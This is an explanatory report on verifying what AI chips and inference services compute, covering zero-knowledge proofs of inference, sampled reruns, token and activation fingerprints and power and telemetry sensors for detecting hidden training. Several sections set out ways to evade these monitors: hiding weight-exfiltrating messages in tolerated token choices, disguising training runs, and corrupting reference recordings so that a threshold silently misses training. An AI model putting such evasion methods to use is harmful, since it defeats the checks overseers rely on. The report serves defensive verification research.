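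Song adds that failures to prove an answer could leak secrets. Whether an honest provider can prove an answer depends on the model's hidden intermediate values, so someone who sent many carefully chosen prompts could learn about those values from which answers the provider fails to prove.

The provider could close the gap by serving the integer version to its customers, but this may make the product worse. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is 8.3% higher. The loss seems smaller on practical tests. The integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within two percentage points of the originals on a general-knowledge test and a set of school mathematics problems.

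noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes a similar restriction at Attestable, a startup that announced $20 million in funding in August 2026 and said it had made zero-knowledge proofs practical. Its early results, also from one H100, use integer matrix products. They allow up to 16,000 tokens of context, and the company calls both limits temporary.

FlashProve-Next, which Song designed as an independent researcher, instead leaves the service unchanged. Software records the floating-point values as the model runs. Afterwards, the prover checks a random sample of computation blocks, and each must be correct within a stated rounding error. If a share σ of the computation is bad, the chance of detecting this with *k* samples is 1 − (1 − σ)*ᵏ*.

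Because a provider could retry in secret until it got a lucky sample, Song assumes up to 2⁶⁴ attempts. With σ at one half, 105 samples leave a 2⁻¹⁰⁵ chance of escaping detection per attempt, or 2⁻⁴¹ over all of them. But this setting would let a provider skip just under half of the computation in every answer without being caught. Song argues that common ways of cheating, such as switching to a smaller model, affect much more than half. Lowering σ to 10% would make proving take about 6.6 times as much computation. The approach has also been demonstrated much less at scale than FlashProve. Its main end-to-end result is for a model with 0.6 billion weights and took 450 seconds of GPU time.

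Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, accept less certainty in return for more speed. Their prover commits to the trace and reveals a few values along random paths from the answer back to the prompt. This cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds. The method's security depends on the statistical observation that models which behave differently leave clearly different traces. Tests on Llama-2-7B supported this, and several natural attacks failed, but a cleverer attack might succeed. The method suits an auditor who can ask many questions and punish a provider caught cheating.

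### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof of inference shows that an answer was computed from a given prompt and a committed set of weights. The proof can be valid even if the answer is wrong or the model is dangerous.

An auditor could use a method much like the Cambridge prototype's to let customers check whether their later answers come from the model that was safety-tested. The auditor would ask for proofs of the test answers and publish the model's commitment with the results. But the developer would see the auditor's questions, because it runs the model. The zero-knowledge proofs would protect only the developer's secrets, whereas the enclaves in the Gemini test were meant to protect the auditor's as well. The 1,024-token limit would also rule out many tests, especially of models that work on long tasks.

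The verifier also needs the complete input and output. Many services add private instructions to a user's message and hide the model's reasoning. With FlashProve, they would apparently have to reveal this text to the verifier. Song's design is meant to keep it secret. Sable is less suitable for closed models because its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak the weights.

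FlashProve also gives users the answer before the proof, so a hacker who had altered the model could do damage in between. A developer could use proofs to discover the tampering, but would need other defences to prevent it. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that neither Anthropic nor any other developer plans to deploy FlashProve.

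Anthropic suggests that a company could also prove that it had looked for a problem and not found one. Before releasing software, for example, it could prove that a particular model had used at least a million tokens to search the code for vulnerabilities. At 39.1 reply tokens a second, one H100 could prove that many in about seven hours, if the work fitted into short requests. The proof would show that the search took place, but not that it was any good, since the company chose the prompts. The company could also leave out another search that did find something.

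Selective disclosure is a bigger problem for Anthropic's proposal that regulators use these proofs to slow the race between developers. A company might have to show that its chips were serving approved models rather than training stronger ones. 孙 notes that proofs of inference cannot rule out simultaneous training. They also do not show which chips did the work. Song describes such a proof as evidence that the provider holds a valid trace, regardless of where or when the provider computed it. A company could produce valid proofs for its public service while training a new model on undeclared chips. Proofs of training raise separate difficulties, and they would still cover only the training runs that a company chose to declare.

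## Can rerunning a sample of a model's work expose a false record?

Rerunning a model takes much less computing than producing a FlashProve proof, and no more than producing the original answer. A small random sample can again be enough to expose a false record. But whoever does the rerun needs the model's weights, which a zero-knowledge proof keeps secret.

Recomputation takes five steps.

1. **Log.** For each request, the provider records the input, the output, the versions of the model and software, and the random seed, which is the number that determines the software's random choices.
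2. **Commit.** The provider commits to the log, so that it cannot change an entry later.
3. **Choose.** The verifier picks entries at random. The provider must not be able to predict or influence the choice.
4. **Rerun.** A trusted machine runs the recorded model on the recorded input with the same seed.
5. **Compare.** The verifier checks the result against the recorded output.

The trusted machine checks the whole recorded text in one prefill pass, which is typically 3 to 10 times faster than generating the text. If it generated each answer again instead, a single different token would change everything after it, because "the cat sat on" and "the cat sat beside" continue differently.

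*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system for a developer that fears a hacker has taken over its servers. The developer reruns answers on its own isolated machine, so the weights stay inside the company. If the developer is the suspect, the weights have to go into a machine that both it and the verifier trust, such as an enclave or a guarded computing cluster.

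### How large does the sample have to be?

If a share *f* of the records is false and the verifier reruns *n* of them, the chance of choosing at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

When *f* is 0.1% and *n* is 3,000, this is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%, however large the log is.

The chance of catching the provider is lower if a rerun does not always expose a false record. Sampling is also likely to miss rare events. If one answer in ten million is false, 3,000 reruns have a 0.03% chance of including a false one. The method is suited to catching cheating that is worthwhile only on a large scale, such as serving a cheaper model.

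Rerunning a sample takes little hardware. Naci Cankaya, who described the Berkeley workshop, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that calls for international limits on AI development. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) estimates that a verifier could rerun 3,200 requests a day, each 6,000 tokens long, from a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, with about three server processors and no GPUs. He estimates that it would need at least ten times as many processors if they had to imitate a GPU's rounding exactly.

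In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya argues that sampling works well against a state that wants to appear compliant, because the verifier has to catch it only once. If 0.1% of records are false and the verifier reruns 700 a day, it has an even chance of choosing a false record on any one day and a 99% chance within a week.

### Why an honest rerun can give a different answer

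Because floating-point arithmetic rounds at each step, the order of the additions can change a sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 + 0.4 = 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101

In the first line, 100.4 rounds down to 100 twice. In the second, 100.8 rounds up to 101. Neither result is a malfunction.

A GPU divides a long sum among many small circuits and then adds up their partial sums. The order of the additions depends on the chip, the software and the amount of work. Services process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software may divide the sums differently when the batch is larger, so the same question can produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times.

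Mixture-of-experts models can magnify these differences. If two experts have almost the same score, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the router picks, and therefore which calculation is performed. Some systems also limit how many tokens each expert handles at once, so the choice of expert can depend on other users' requests.

Most rounding differences do not change the chosen token. But when two tokens are nearly tied, rounding can change which one is chosen, and that can alter the rest of the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in which the model Qwen3-235B answered one prompt 1,000 times. The software always picked the highest-scoring token, so it made no random choices, but the model still gave 80 different answers.

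### Accepting small differences

At AViD, Roy Rinberg presented a prototype that handles non-determinism. The recap does not describe its design, but Rinberg co-wrote both of the 2025 papers above, which measure how far each recorded token is from the one the verifier expects.

Their main method, Token-DiFR, relies on the seed. Many services choose a token by adding random noise to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. Anyone with the seed can generate the same noise. Suppose the verifier's rerun gives these totals:

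| Token | Model's score | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| beside | 4.2 | 1.0 | 5.2 |
| under | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

The verifier expects "on". If the record contains "beside", the gap is 0.1, which rounding could explain. If it contains "under", the gap is 3.9, which rounding almost certainly could not explain. Token-DiFR limits the effect of very large gaps and averages the results over many tokens.

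Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using 2,000 prompts and about a million output tokens for each set-up. When a model had been run as claimed, more than 98% of the tokens matched exactly on rerun. After 300 tokens, Token-DiFR could distinguish almost perfectly between the original model and one with weights compressed to four bits. Detecting a subtler change, compression of the model's working memory of earlier text, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

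The test was less sensitive when the honest runs came from a mixture of chips. The standard version could reliably detect a small increase in the randomness setting when the provider and verifier used the same equipment, but not when Qwen3-30B-A3B ran on both A100s and H200s. Switching from one common program for running models to another also made about as much difference as the memory compression did, so someone has to decide which differences count as honest.

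Providers have their own reasons to run such checks. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug that for weeks kept Anthropic's service from choosing the most likely tokens, so Thai or Chinese characters sometimes appeared in answers to English prompts. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote both papers.

### How much could a cheat hide?

A dishonest provider can do anything that stays within the verifier's tolerance. When two tokens would both pass, it can choose between them to encode part of a hidden message. It might also alter its software slightly to free computing power for other work.

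Rinberg and colleagues study hidden messages because a hacker could use them to smuggle out a model's weights in ordinary answers. They describe the problem as a game.

1. The game draws a random string of *n* bits, which stands for the weights, and a seed.
2. The hacked server receives both and writes an answer.
3. A checker, called the warden, examines the answer and the seed. If it raises an alarm, the attacker loses.
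4. Otherwise, an accomplice outside tries to recover the string from the answer. The attacker wins if every bit is right.

A good warden rarely flags an honest answer and leaves the attacker with little more than the 2⁻ⁿ chance of guessing the string. If the warden would accept *N* different answers, the attacker's choice among them can carry at most log₂ *N* bits, whatever code the attacker uses. For example, if an answer has 1,000 tokens and the warden would accept either of two tokens at 20 positions, there are 2²⁰ acceptable answers. The answer can then carry 20 bits, or 0.02 bits per token.

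The warden decides which tokens to accept by estimating how likely each one is in an honest run with that seed. Rinberg and colleagues give two estimators because services choose tokens in two ways. The first estimator is a form of Token-DiFR. The second is for services that lay the tokens' probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and choose the token at a random point. If the first token covers the line from 0 to 0.60 and the seed gives the point 0.59, a small rounding error could shift the choice to the second token. The second estimator centres a bell curve on 0.59 and measures how much of the curve lies over the recorded token's part of the line.

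The team tested the Token-DiFR version on four models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the warden cut the information an attacker could send to less than 0.5% of the maximum. An attacker who could have stolen a one-terabyte model in about a day would need more than 200 days. The paper reports inconsistent false-alarm rates, below 1% in its abstract and 0.01% in its main text.

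The time also depends on how much text the service produces. Qwen3's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, so an unchecked token can carry about 17 bits, and 0.5% of that is nearly 0.1 bits. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* applies this rate to a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. If an attacker controlled every answer, the cluster could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to send a one-terabyte model in under three days. A 200-fold slowdown may give a company time to respond to a hacker, but it is much less reassuring if the suspect is a state that runs the whole cluster.

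### False alarms over months of monitoring

Even if false alarms are rare for any one token, a verifier that checks enough tokens is almost certain to raise one. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested the 2025 rule by raising an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. Nearly every series of honest answers set off the alarm within 250 answers. This was a harsh way to apply the rule, since the 2025 paper had left open how to combine evidence from many tokens.

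Their replacement keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each answer, the monitor checks for a mismatch at a position where the two leading tokens were not close. Let *A* be 1 if there is one and 0 if not, and let *q* be a cautious upper estimate of how often this happens in honest answers. The monitor multiplies the score by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*)

where it chooses λ before seeing the answer. If *q* is 0.1 and λ is 2, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 2.8 and any other answer multiplies it by 0.8. If 10% of honest answers are suspicious, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so honest work does not raise the score on average. But if half the answers are suspicious, the score reaches about 283 after 14 answers.

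A score of this kind has at most a 1 in 200 (0.5%) chance of ever reaching 200 on honest work, however long the monitoring lasts. This follows from a theorem called Ville's inequality. A mistaken estimate of *q* adds at most another 0.5%, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%. The full method computes seven such scores, each with a different definition of "close", and averages them.

In the experiments, the monitor raised no false alarms. It caught every attacker who did not know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knows the seed can limit the cheating to places where honest runs also tend to differ, which makes it much harder to detect. The last column of the table shows the share of these attacks that the monitor caught within 250 answers, at the highest leak rate tested for each model.

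| Model | Mixture of experts? | Honest tokens that differed | Honest answers with a difference | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 0.40% | 41.2% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | No | 0.55% | 79.2% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Yes | 1.65% | 74.8% | 0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | Yes | 1.75% | 87.2% | 1.7% |

The monitor failed on the two mixture-of-experts models, whose honest runs differed most. This is worrying because most frontier models use that design, although four models are too few to show that the design caused the failure. The undetected leaks carried only 0.03 to 0.05 bits per token, which is slow for stealing weights but could be enough for a small secret such as an encryption key.

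The 1% guarantee also depends on future requests resembling those used to estimate *q*. The verifier may have to estimate *q* again whenever the provider changes its model, chips or software, or users start asking different kinds of questions.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

A compressed model often picks the same token as the original, so the token is weak evidence of how it was calculated. In some methods, the provider therefore saves a fingerprint of the model's activations, its intermediate values, while the model answers.

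TOPLOC, an earlier method, records the 128 largest values in the model's final layer and their positions. Karvonen and colleagues propose Activation-DiFR, which multiplies the thousands of activation values for a token by a random matrix to produce a fingerprint of a few numbers. The verifier does the same in its rerun and measures the distance between the two fingerprints. Such matrices roughly preserve distances, so very different activations almost always give different fingerprints.

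Activation-DiFR detected four-bit compression after two tokens, compared with about 300 for Token-DiFR. It also needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. In a hard case with different chips on each side, it needed 7.25 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 32.

Neither kind of fingerprint can show that the model generated the text. A provider could write any answer it liked, run the correct model over it and record genuine fingerprints. This would save no computing, so fingerprints are useful for catching a provider that wants to cut costs but much less useful for catching one that wants to tamper with answers. Token-DiFR does check the choice of tokens, so it works well alongside fingerprints.

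### Reproducing every bit

If a rerun could match the original exactly, the verifier would need no tolerance. Cankaya argues in a paper on bit-exact verification that exact matches are already possible for most inference on Nvidia chips. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the paper won the best paper award at a workshop on technical AI governance at the machine-learning conference ICML.

Cankaya ran ordinary inference software, without special settings, on rented GPUs. Repeated runs under the same conditions gave identical results, even on different GPUs of the same type, except when the software added numbers in whatever order the GPU's circuits finished. He found this only in some programs for compressed models. Qwen3 8B, for example, gave repeatable results with one program for compressed models and varying results with another.

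A provider would need to record five things for an exact rerun:

- the model of chip
- the exact weights, in the compressed or uncompressed form that it used
- how it divided the work among chips
- the versions of all the software, including any custom programs
- the batch size at each step

Most of these rarely change. Recording the batch size adds one number per step, but a service that mixes prompt processing with answer generation also has to record the lengths of the texts in each batch. In Cankaya's tests, the content of other users' requests made no difference.

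This seems to contradict Karvonen and colleagues, who write that exact reproduction is rarely achievable in practice, because the two start from different assumptions. Karvonen and colleagues assume a verifier that has to accept many combinations of chips and software. Cankaya assumes that the provider records its exact set-up and that the verifier can copy it. A company can do this for its own security checks. A rival government that copied the set-up would learn how the company runs its models efficiently, so the rerun would have to take place where the government could not read the details.

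The verifier can rerun the work on a different kind of chip. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of four Nvidia GPUs: the A100, H100, L40 and L40S. For one operation, he recorded the GPU's output for every possible 32-bit input in a four-gigabyte table. In a test of one part of Qwen3 4B on a 4,000-token text, all 71 million intermediate values matched.

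Qwen3 4B is a small model that does not use a mixture of experts. Larger mixture-of-experts models gave identical results in repeated GPU runs, but Cankaya has not extended the imitation program to them. His experiments also cover only inference on Nvidia chips, and training more often uses additions whose order varies.

Other researchers change the provider's software so that the batch size does not affect the results. Thinking Machines Lab's system lost about 20% of its speed when it did this, according to Cankaya, while the Chinese company DeepSeek reports very little slowdown for its V4 model. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) instead replaces floating-point numbers with integers, as FlashProve does, because the order of integer additions does not affect the result. Its software gives identical results on ordinary processors and GPUs. The paper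 compares its speed only with a slower version of the same software, so it is unclear how much the method would slow a commercial service.

Cankaya sees a benefit in leaving the software alone. Rounding errors depend on the batch size, so they could reveal that an operator had added unreported requests to a batch. But he found that the batch size stopped affecting the numbers when the model was reading texts longer than about 4,000 tokens, so rounding errors would not reveal extra requests in those cases.

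Exact comparison leaves no room to hide messages in the choice of tokens, but a mismatch does not prove cheating, because a stray cosmic ray can flip a bit in a chip's memory. In his system overview, Cankaya says that rival states would need to test for such faults beforehand and agree on how to investigate a mismatch. Dismissing every mismatch as a fault would give a cheat an excuse, but the agreement would soon collapse if the states treated each one as a violation.

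### Is the log complete?

A provider can pass every rerun by leaving its dishonest work out of the log. Rinberg and colleagues assume that a trusted, tamper-evident log records every message leaving the server. This assumption is reasonable when a company controls the logging and is looking for a hacker elsewhere in its systems, but not when the company itself is being checked.

Anjay Friedman of RAND led an AViD break-out session on this problem. *AViD Workshop 2026* gives no details of his proposals, but a fuller account of one approach, to which he contributed, appeared in April. That paper, Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, proposes recording data on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world.

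A network tap is a device that copies the traffic on a cable. In this design, it timestamps each piece of data, hashes it, and sends the signed hash to the verifier. The operator keeps the data. Later the verifier picks some hashes, and the operator has to load the matching data into a secure cluster, where the work is rerun. Because the verifier already has the hashes, the operator cannot substitute other data or deny that the traffic existed. This works only if every cable out of the building has a tap.

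The operator also has to be sure that the tap sends out only hashes. *If you can't trust then verify*, a forum post, suggests passing each message through the operator, who recomputes the hash before forwarding the message. The proposal to fingerprint all of a cluster's traffic instead uses an optical splitter, which gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives.

That proposal also addresses messages hidden in the labels and timing of network traffic. A sender can partly choose the labels' values and can encode information in the timing of each packet. The gateway device overwrites the labels with random numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule. To produce each random number, the operator and the verifier each commit to a number. They then reveal both numbers and combine them. Neither can control the result if the other chose its number at random.

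The traffic is surprisingly small. In his note on taps, Cankaya estimates that a group of 256 GPUs, worth about $10 million, sends out 385,000 tokens a second. At 250 bytes per token, most of which is standard packaging around the token, that comes to about 0.77 gigabits a second, well within the capacity of an ordinary network card. For a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, he estimates that the equipment would cost about $885,000 even if the real traffic were 100 times as high. That is about 0.01% of the estimated $9.3 billion cost of xAI's Colossus 1.

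Storage is a larger task. At the basic rate, the operator of 200,000 GPUs would have to store about 6.5 petabytes a day, although the repetitive packaging should compress well. The data would include customers' conversations, and Cankaya notes that laws on keeping such conversations vary. If the tap records encrypted traffic, the operator also has to keep the keys.

Nobody has yet tested the whole design. Financial exchanges already use similar taps to record trades, which is good evidence that the hardware is fast enough. But the operator of a data centre, unlike a stock trader at an exchange, controls the building and could try to bypass the taps by sending data by radio or through the power lines. Guards and sensors would have to check for data leaving by these or other routes.

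Taps at the edge of the site record only what enters or leaves. If an operator trained a secret model and kept it inside the building, the log might contain no sign of it, and the verifier would need evidence from the chips or their surroundings to detect the training.

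## What can sensors outside the chip reveal about its work?

A sensor that measures the current in a chip's power cable can provide some of that evidence, because a chip draws power in different patterns when it is training, running inference or idling. In November 2026 Tom Kimpson, a researcher at the University of Melbourne and MATS, tested such a monitor on one chip. It detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, but in a large data centre it might raise thousands of false alarms an hour.

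### How different work draws power

A chip uses most of its power when its circuits switch. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from the standard formula:

*P* = α*CV*²*f* + *P*₀

*C* is the capacitance of the circuits, *V* the supply voltage and *f* the clock frequency. α is the share of the circuits that switch on each clock tick, and *P*₀ is the power the chip uses regardless of switching. Different kinds of work change α, which changes the current the chip draws.

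- **Idling** involves little switching. An idle A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts, depending partly on whether it had just finished heavy work.
- **Inference** has two stages. Reading a prompt keeps the arithmetic circuits busy, while generating an answer mostly means waiting for weights to arrive from memory. Requests join and leave the batch all the time, so the power varies without a steady rhythm.
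- **Training** repeats a cycle. A forward pass computes the model's predictions, a backward pass works out how each weight should change, and an optimizer update changes the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The update mostly waits for memory, so the power dips.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded these patterns on an Nvidia H200. They clamped a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop of wire, around the chip's power cables. A changing current creates a changing magnetic field, which produces a voltage in the coil. Their probe produces 50 millivolts per amp, so a 10-amp swing appears as half a volt.

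The probe responds only to changes in current faster than about 34 cycles a second, so it cannot measure a steady current. Slower patterns still show up because the strength of the fast ripple in the current depends on the chip's work.

A classifier turns the recording into a verdict in four steps.

1. It cuts the recording into short windows, in this case five seconds long.
2. It reduces each window to a few dozen numbers, called features, such as how much of the variation falls within a certain range of frequencies.
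3. It passes the features to hundreds of decision trees. Each tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about them and votes for a type of work. The trees together are called a random forest.
4. It reports training if enough trees vote for it.

Gargiulo and Kulp used their forest to tell first whether the work was AI, and then whether it was training or inference. Their data were 930 recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, including an idle chip. The forest was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data.

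The researchers also tried four ways of disguising training, which reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. They trained a forest classifier on three disguises at a time and tested it on the one left out. It caught at least 99% of cases for three of the four disguises. For the other, it caught 48% to 88%, depending on the model, and adding a rule that looks for the optimizer's power dip raised this to at least 98%.

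### Why less detail can be better

*AViD Workshop 2026* describes analog sensors as noisier and coarser than the other methods. The organisers argue that this can be an advantage between rival states, which worry most about leaking valuable information. A government might accept a sensor that distinguishes training from inference if it could not reveal how the model works or what its users ask.

Very detailed recordings from outside the chip can reveal information about a model's output. MATS's *Gabriel Kulp* gives the example of an observer who uses radio signals, sound or power fluctuations to work out which experts a mixture-of-experts model used, and then guesses the words it produced. Kulp's research group at MATS fits sensors to a data-centre GPU to look for such leaks.

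Kulp and Amir Nuriyev led an AViD break-out session on using the same physics defensively. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, they discussed early work on measuring the power signatures of AI chips to classify workloads broadly without leaking secrets. The recap gives no measurements or details of the discussion. Kulp's paper with Gargiulo appeared about four months later.

The classifier did almost as well when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one in every 256 readings, reducing the rate from about 10 million a second to about 39,000. This result supports the case for coarse sensors, and a verifier could therefore choose a slower one. Nobody has established how much a slower recording would still leak, so the operator would want to test that before agreeing to it.

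The organisers also argue that a sensor is easier to trust than an attestation report, because its readings need not pass through the operator's hardware or software. The operator can still change the work to alter the signal, but that usually slows the work. The verifier also has to protect the sensor from tampering, which may require a continuous presence on site.

### A model that knows only permitted work

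A classifier like Gargiulo and Kulp's learns from examples of training, so it may miss training that is disguised in an unfamiliar way. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested an alternative that needs no such examples. The operator declares what the chip will do, the verifier records the chip doing it, and the monitor later flags anything that looks different from the recording.

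Kimpson used one H200 at Amodo, with a Rogowski coil that took about 200,000 readings a second. He made 62 recordings totalling 23.4 hours over several days. The permitted work was idling and both stages of inference. All the AI work used a small language model with 168 million weights.

The monitor is an isolation forest, which measures how easy it is to separate one recording from the rest. Each tree picks a feature at random, cuts its range at a random point, and repeats this until every recording is alone. Unusual recordings take fewer cuts to isolate. For example, if one value is 90 and the rest lie between 10 and 20, a random cut between 10 and 90 has an 88% chance of separating the 90.

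Kimpson fitted the forest to 680 five-second windows of permitted work, a little under an hour. He then scored 340 windows of permitted work from another day and set the threshold at 0.629, so that 95% of them scored below it. During continuous monitoring, a new window starts every second, and an alarm begins when three of five consecutive windows score above the threshold.

The model flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including disguised training. On the day set aside for testing, it flagged 0.6% of the windows of declared inference and 0.1% of the idle ones.

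That day's recordings also contained the 188 episodes of hidden training, which lasted between five seconds and four minutes. The median delay before an alarm was 3.0 seconds. An alarm was already on when 47 of the episodes began, and Kimpson counted those as caught. The 8.8 hours of permitted work produced one false alarm.

These are strong results for a method given no examples of training, but the margin was thin. Permitted windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while training and other undeclared work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The disguises did not adapt to the detector, whereas a determined state's would. A commercial service would also run many models under changing demand, and the verifier would have to record every kind of permitted work.

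An alarm means that the work was undeclared but doesn't show that it was training. When the chip ran undeclared work unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

A classifier trained elsewhere can also mistake prompt reading for training. Kimpson rebuilt two of Gargiulo and Kulp's forests from their published data and tested them on his own recordings. The forest trained on examples of disguised training flagged every window of prompt reading as training. The other, trained without those examples, flagged only 2.4% of those windows but completely missed one of the hidden training runs.

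### When the reference recording is wrong

The method depends on the reference recordings of permitted work, which Kimpson used to fit the model and set the threshold. The verifier makes these recordings on the operator's own chips, where the operator could run something else at the same time.

When Kimpson left idling and prompt reading out of the reference, the monitor signalled an alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. He calls this a loud failure because the verifier can see that something is wrong.

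A corrupted reference can instead fail silently. The threshold is set so that 95% of the recordings used to set it score below it. If about 5% of those recordings contain training, the threshold can rise to the scores that training produces. Kimpson added 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds, to the 340 windows that set the threshold. The monitor then missed every window of one hidden run and raised no extra alarms on permitted work.

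Honest mistakes can have the same effect. In another test, Kimpson fitted the model only to answer generation but included idling when he set the threshold. The model scored idling as so unusual that the threshold rose to 0.786, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes.

A verifier can check for this by testing whether the monitor flags known training. This test would have exposed the monitor with the threshold of 0.786, which flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training. But the monitor with 18 corrupted windows would have passed, because it still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training. To catch it, the test has to include training that looks much more like permitted work.

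Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recording under conditions that prevent the operator from training. The recording should also cover several sessions. In a rough check, a short reference from one day flagged 29% of the inference recorded on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of its own run.

### 100,000 chips

If a data centre monitored 100,000 chips separately, and each chip's monitor gave one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the data centre would have about 11,000 false alarms an hour. For it to have only one a day, each monitor could give no more than one false alarm every 274 years.

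One alarm is too few to establish the false-alarm rate, and it came while the chip was idle. Kimpson monitored declared inference for less than half an hour on the test day. The table shows his approximate 95% upper limits on the rate and what they would mean for 100,000 chips.

| Permitted work | Hours monitored | False alarms | Upper limit per chip, per hour | Upper limit for 100,000 chips, per hour |
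|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating answers | 0.475 | 0 | 6.3 | 630,000 |
| Idling | 8.35 | 1 | 0.6 | 60,000 |

The true rates could be far lower, but it would take much longer recordings of busy chips to find out.

Large training runs use many chips at once, so a verifier could ignore isolated alarms. At Kimpson's overall rate, a chip has about a 0.19% chance of raising a false alarm in any given minute. If false alarms were independent, the chance of at least four in the same minute among the eight chips of one server would be about

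70 × 0.0019⁴ ≈ 1 in a billion

With 12,500 such servers, this would happen about once every two months. However, the chips are probably not independent, because a software update could change the power pattern of every chip at once. Kimpson did not test groups of chips.

Another option is to put one meter on the whole building's power supply. When many chips train a model together, they alternate between computing and exchanging results, so their combined power rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that looks for this cycle. The cycle's frequency drifts, partly because every step has to wait for the slowest chip, so the detector tracks the strongest frequency as it changes.

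In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute windows, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter needs to take only two readings a second, but each reading must average the power over half a second or less. Averaging over a time τ multiplies the size of a cycle with frequency *f* by

|sin(π*f*τ) / (π*f*τ)|

If a signal cycles once per second, averaging it over half a second preserves 64% of the swing. Averaging over one second removes the swing completely, because each reading covers one full cycle.

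A 1% false-alarm rate still means about three false alarms a day for each meter. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows into a running score, much as Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues do for recorded answers. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the score raised three false alarms. It caught at least 87% of runs within a day, even when the operator used the most effective disguise the researchers found. In a small experiment, that disguise increased the computing needed for training by 93%.

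This is promising for large sites, but the evidence comes from simulated power data, including a model of inference that nobody has checked against real measurements. The detector also responds to any regular cycle of about the right speed, which a large batch of inference jobs or a chip's own power controls could produce.

Power is a much weaker guide to how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham found that the energy per operation on A100s ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules, depending mainly on the number format. In the worst case, a power reading alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity in its declared format. The figure fell to 5.9% under the strictest extra conditions they considered, which included rerunning the declared work.

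### The chip's own telemetry

Nvidia's chips already report their power use, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and data traffic. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine of these readings, taken once a second, instead of adding a sensor. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, totalling about 117 GPU-hours.

Their random forest distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. When they trained it on eight of the nine GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it was at least 99% accurate, whichever model they left out. The two current-probe studies each used a single H200. The hardest disguises came from an attacker who had studied an earlier version of the classifier. The classifier detected 43% to 87% of the training disguised in these ways when they had given it no examples of that type of disguise.

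Telemetry also has a false-alarm problem. The classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of the recordings that contained no training. At that rate, one round of checks on 100,000 chips doing permitted work would flag about 3,060 of them.

The method is cheap and does not slow the chip, but the readings reach the verifier through software that the operator controls. A dishonest operator could invent them, or replay readings from a permitted job while training a model. Rahman and Tajdari say that a verifier would need three guarantees from the hardware:

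- The operator cannot alter the readings before the monitoring program receives them.
- The chip signs the readings in a way that prevents anyone from replacing them or replaying old ones.
- The machine can prove that it is running the approved monitoring program and classifier.

These guarantees again require most of the trust in the chip and its maker that attestation requires. A cloud company watching its customers may accept this because it controls the machines, but a state inspecting a rival's data centre has much less reason to.

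An external meter could expose false power readings in the telemetry, but it could not confirm what the chip reports about its memory. Rahman and Tajdari compared a desktop computer's reported power with readings from a smart plug for 49 workloads. Manifund's *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors* describes a follow-up project that uses external sensors because an operator could fake the telemetry.

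## Can training and undeclared computing be verified as well?

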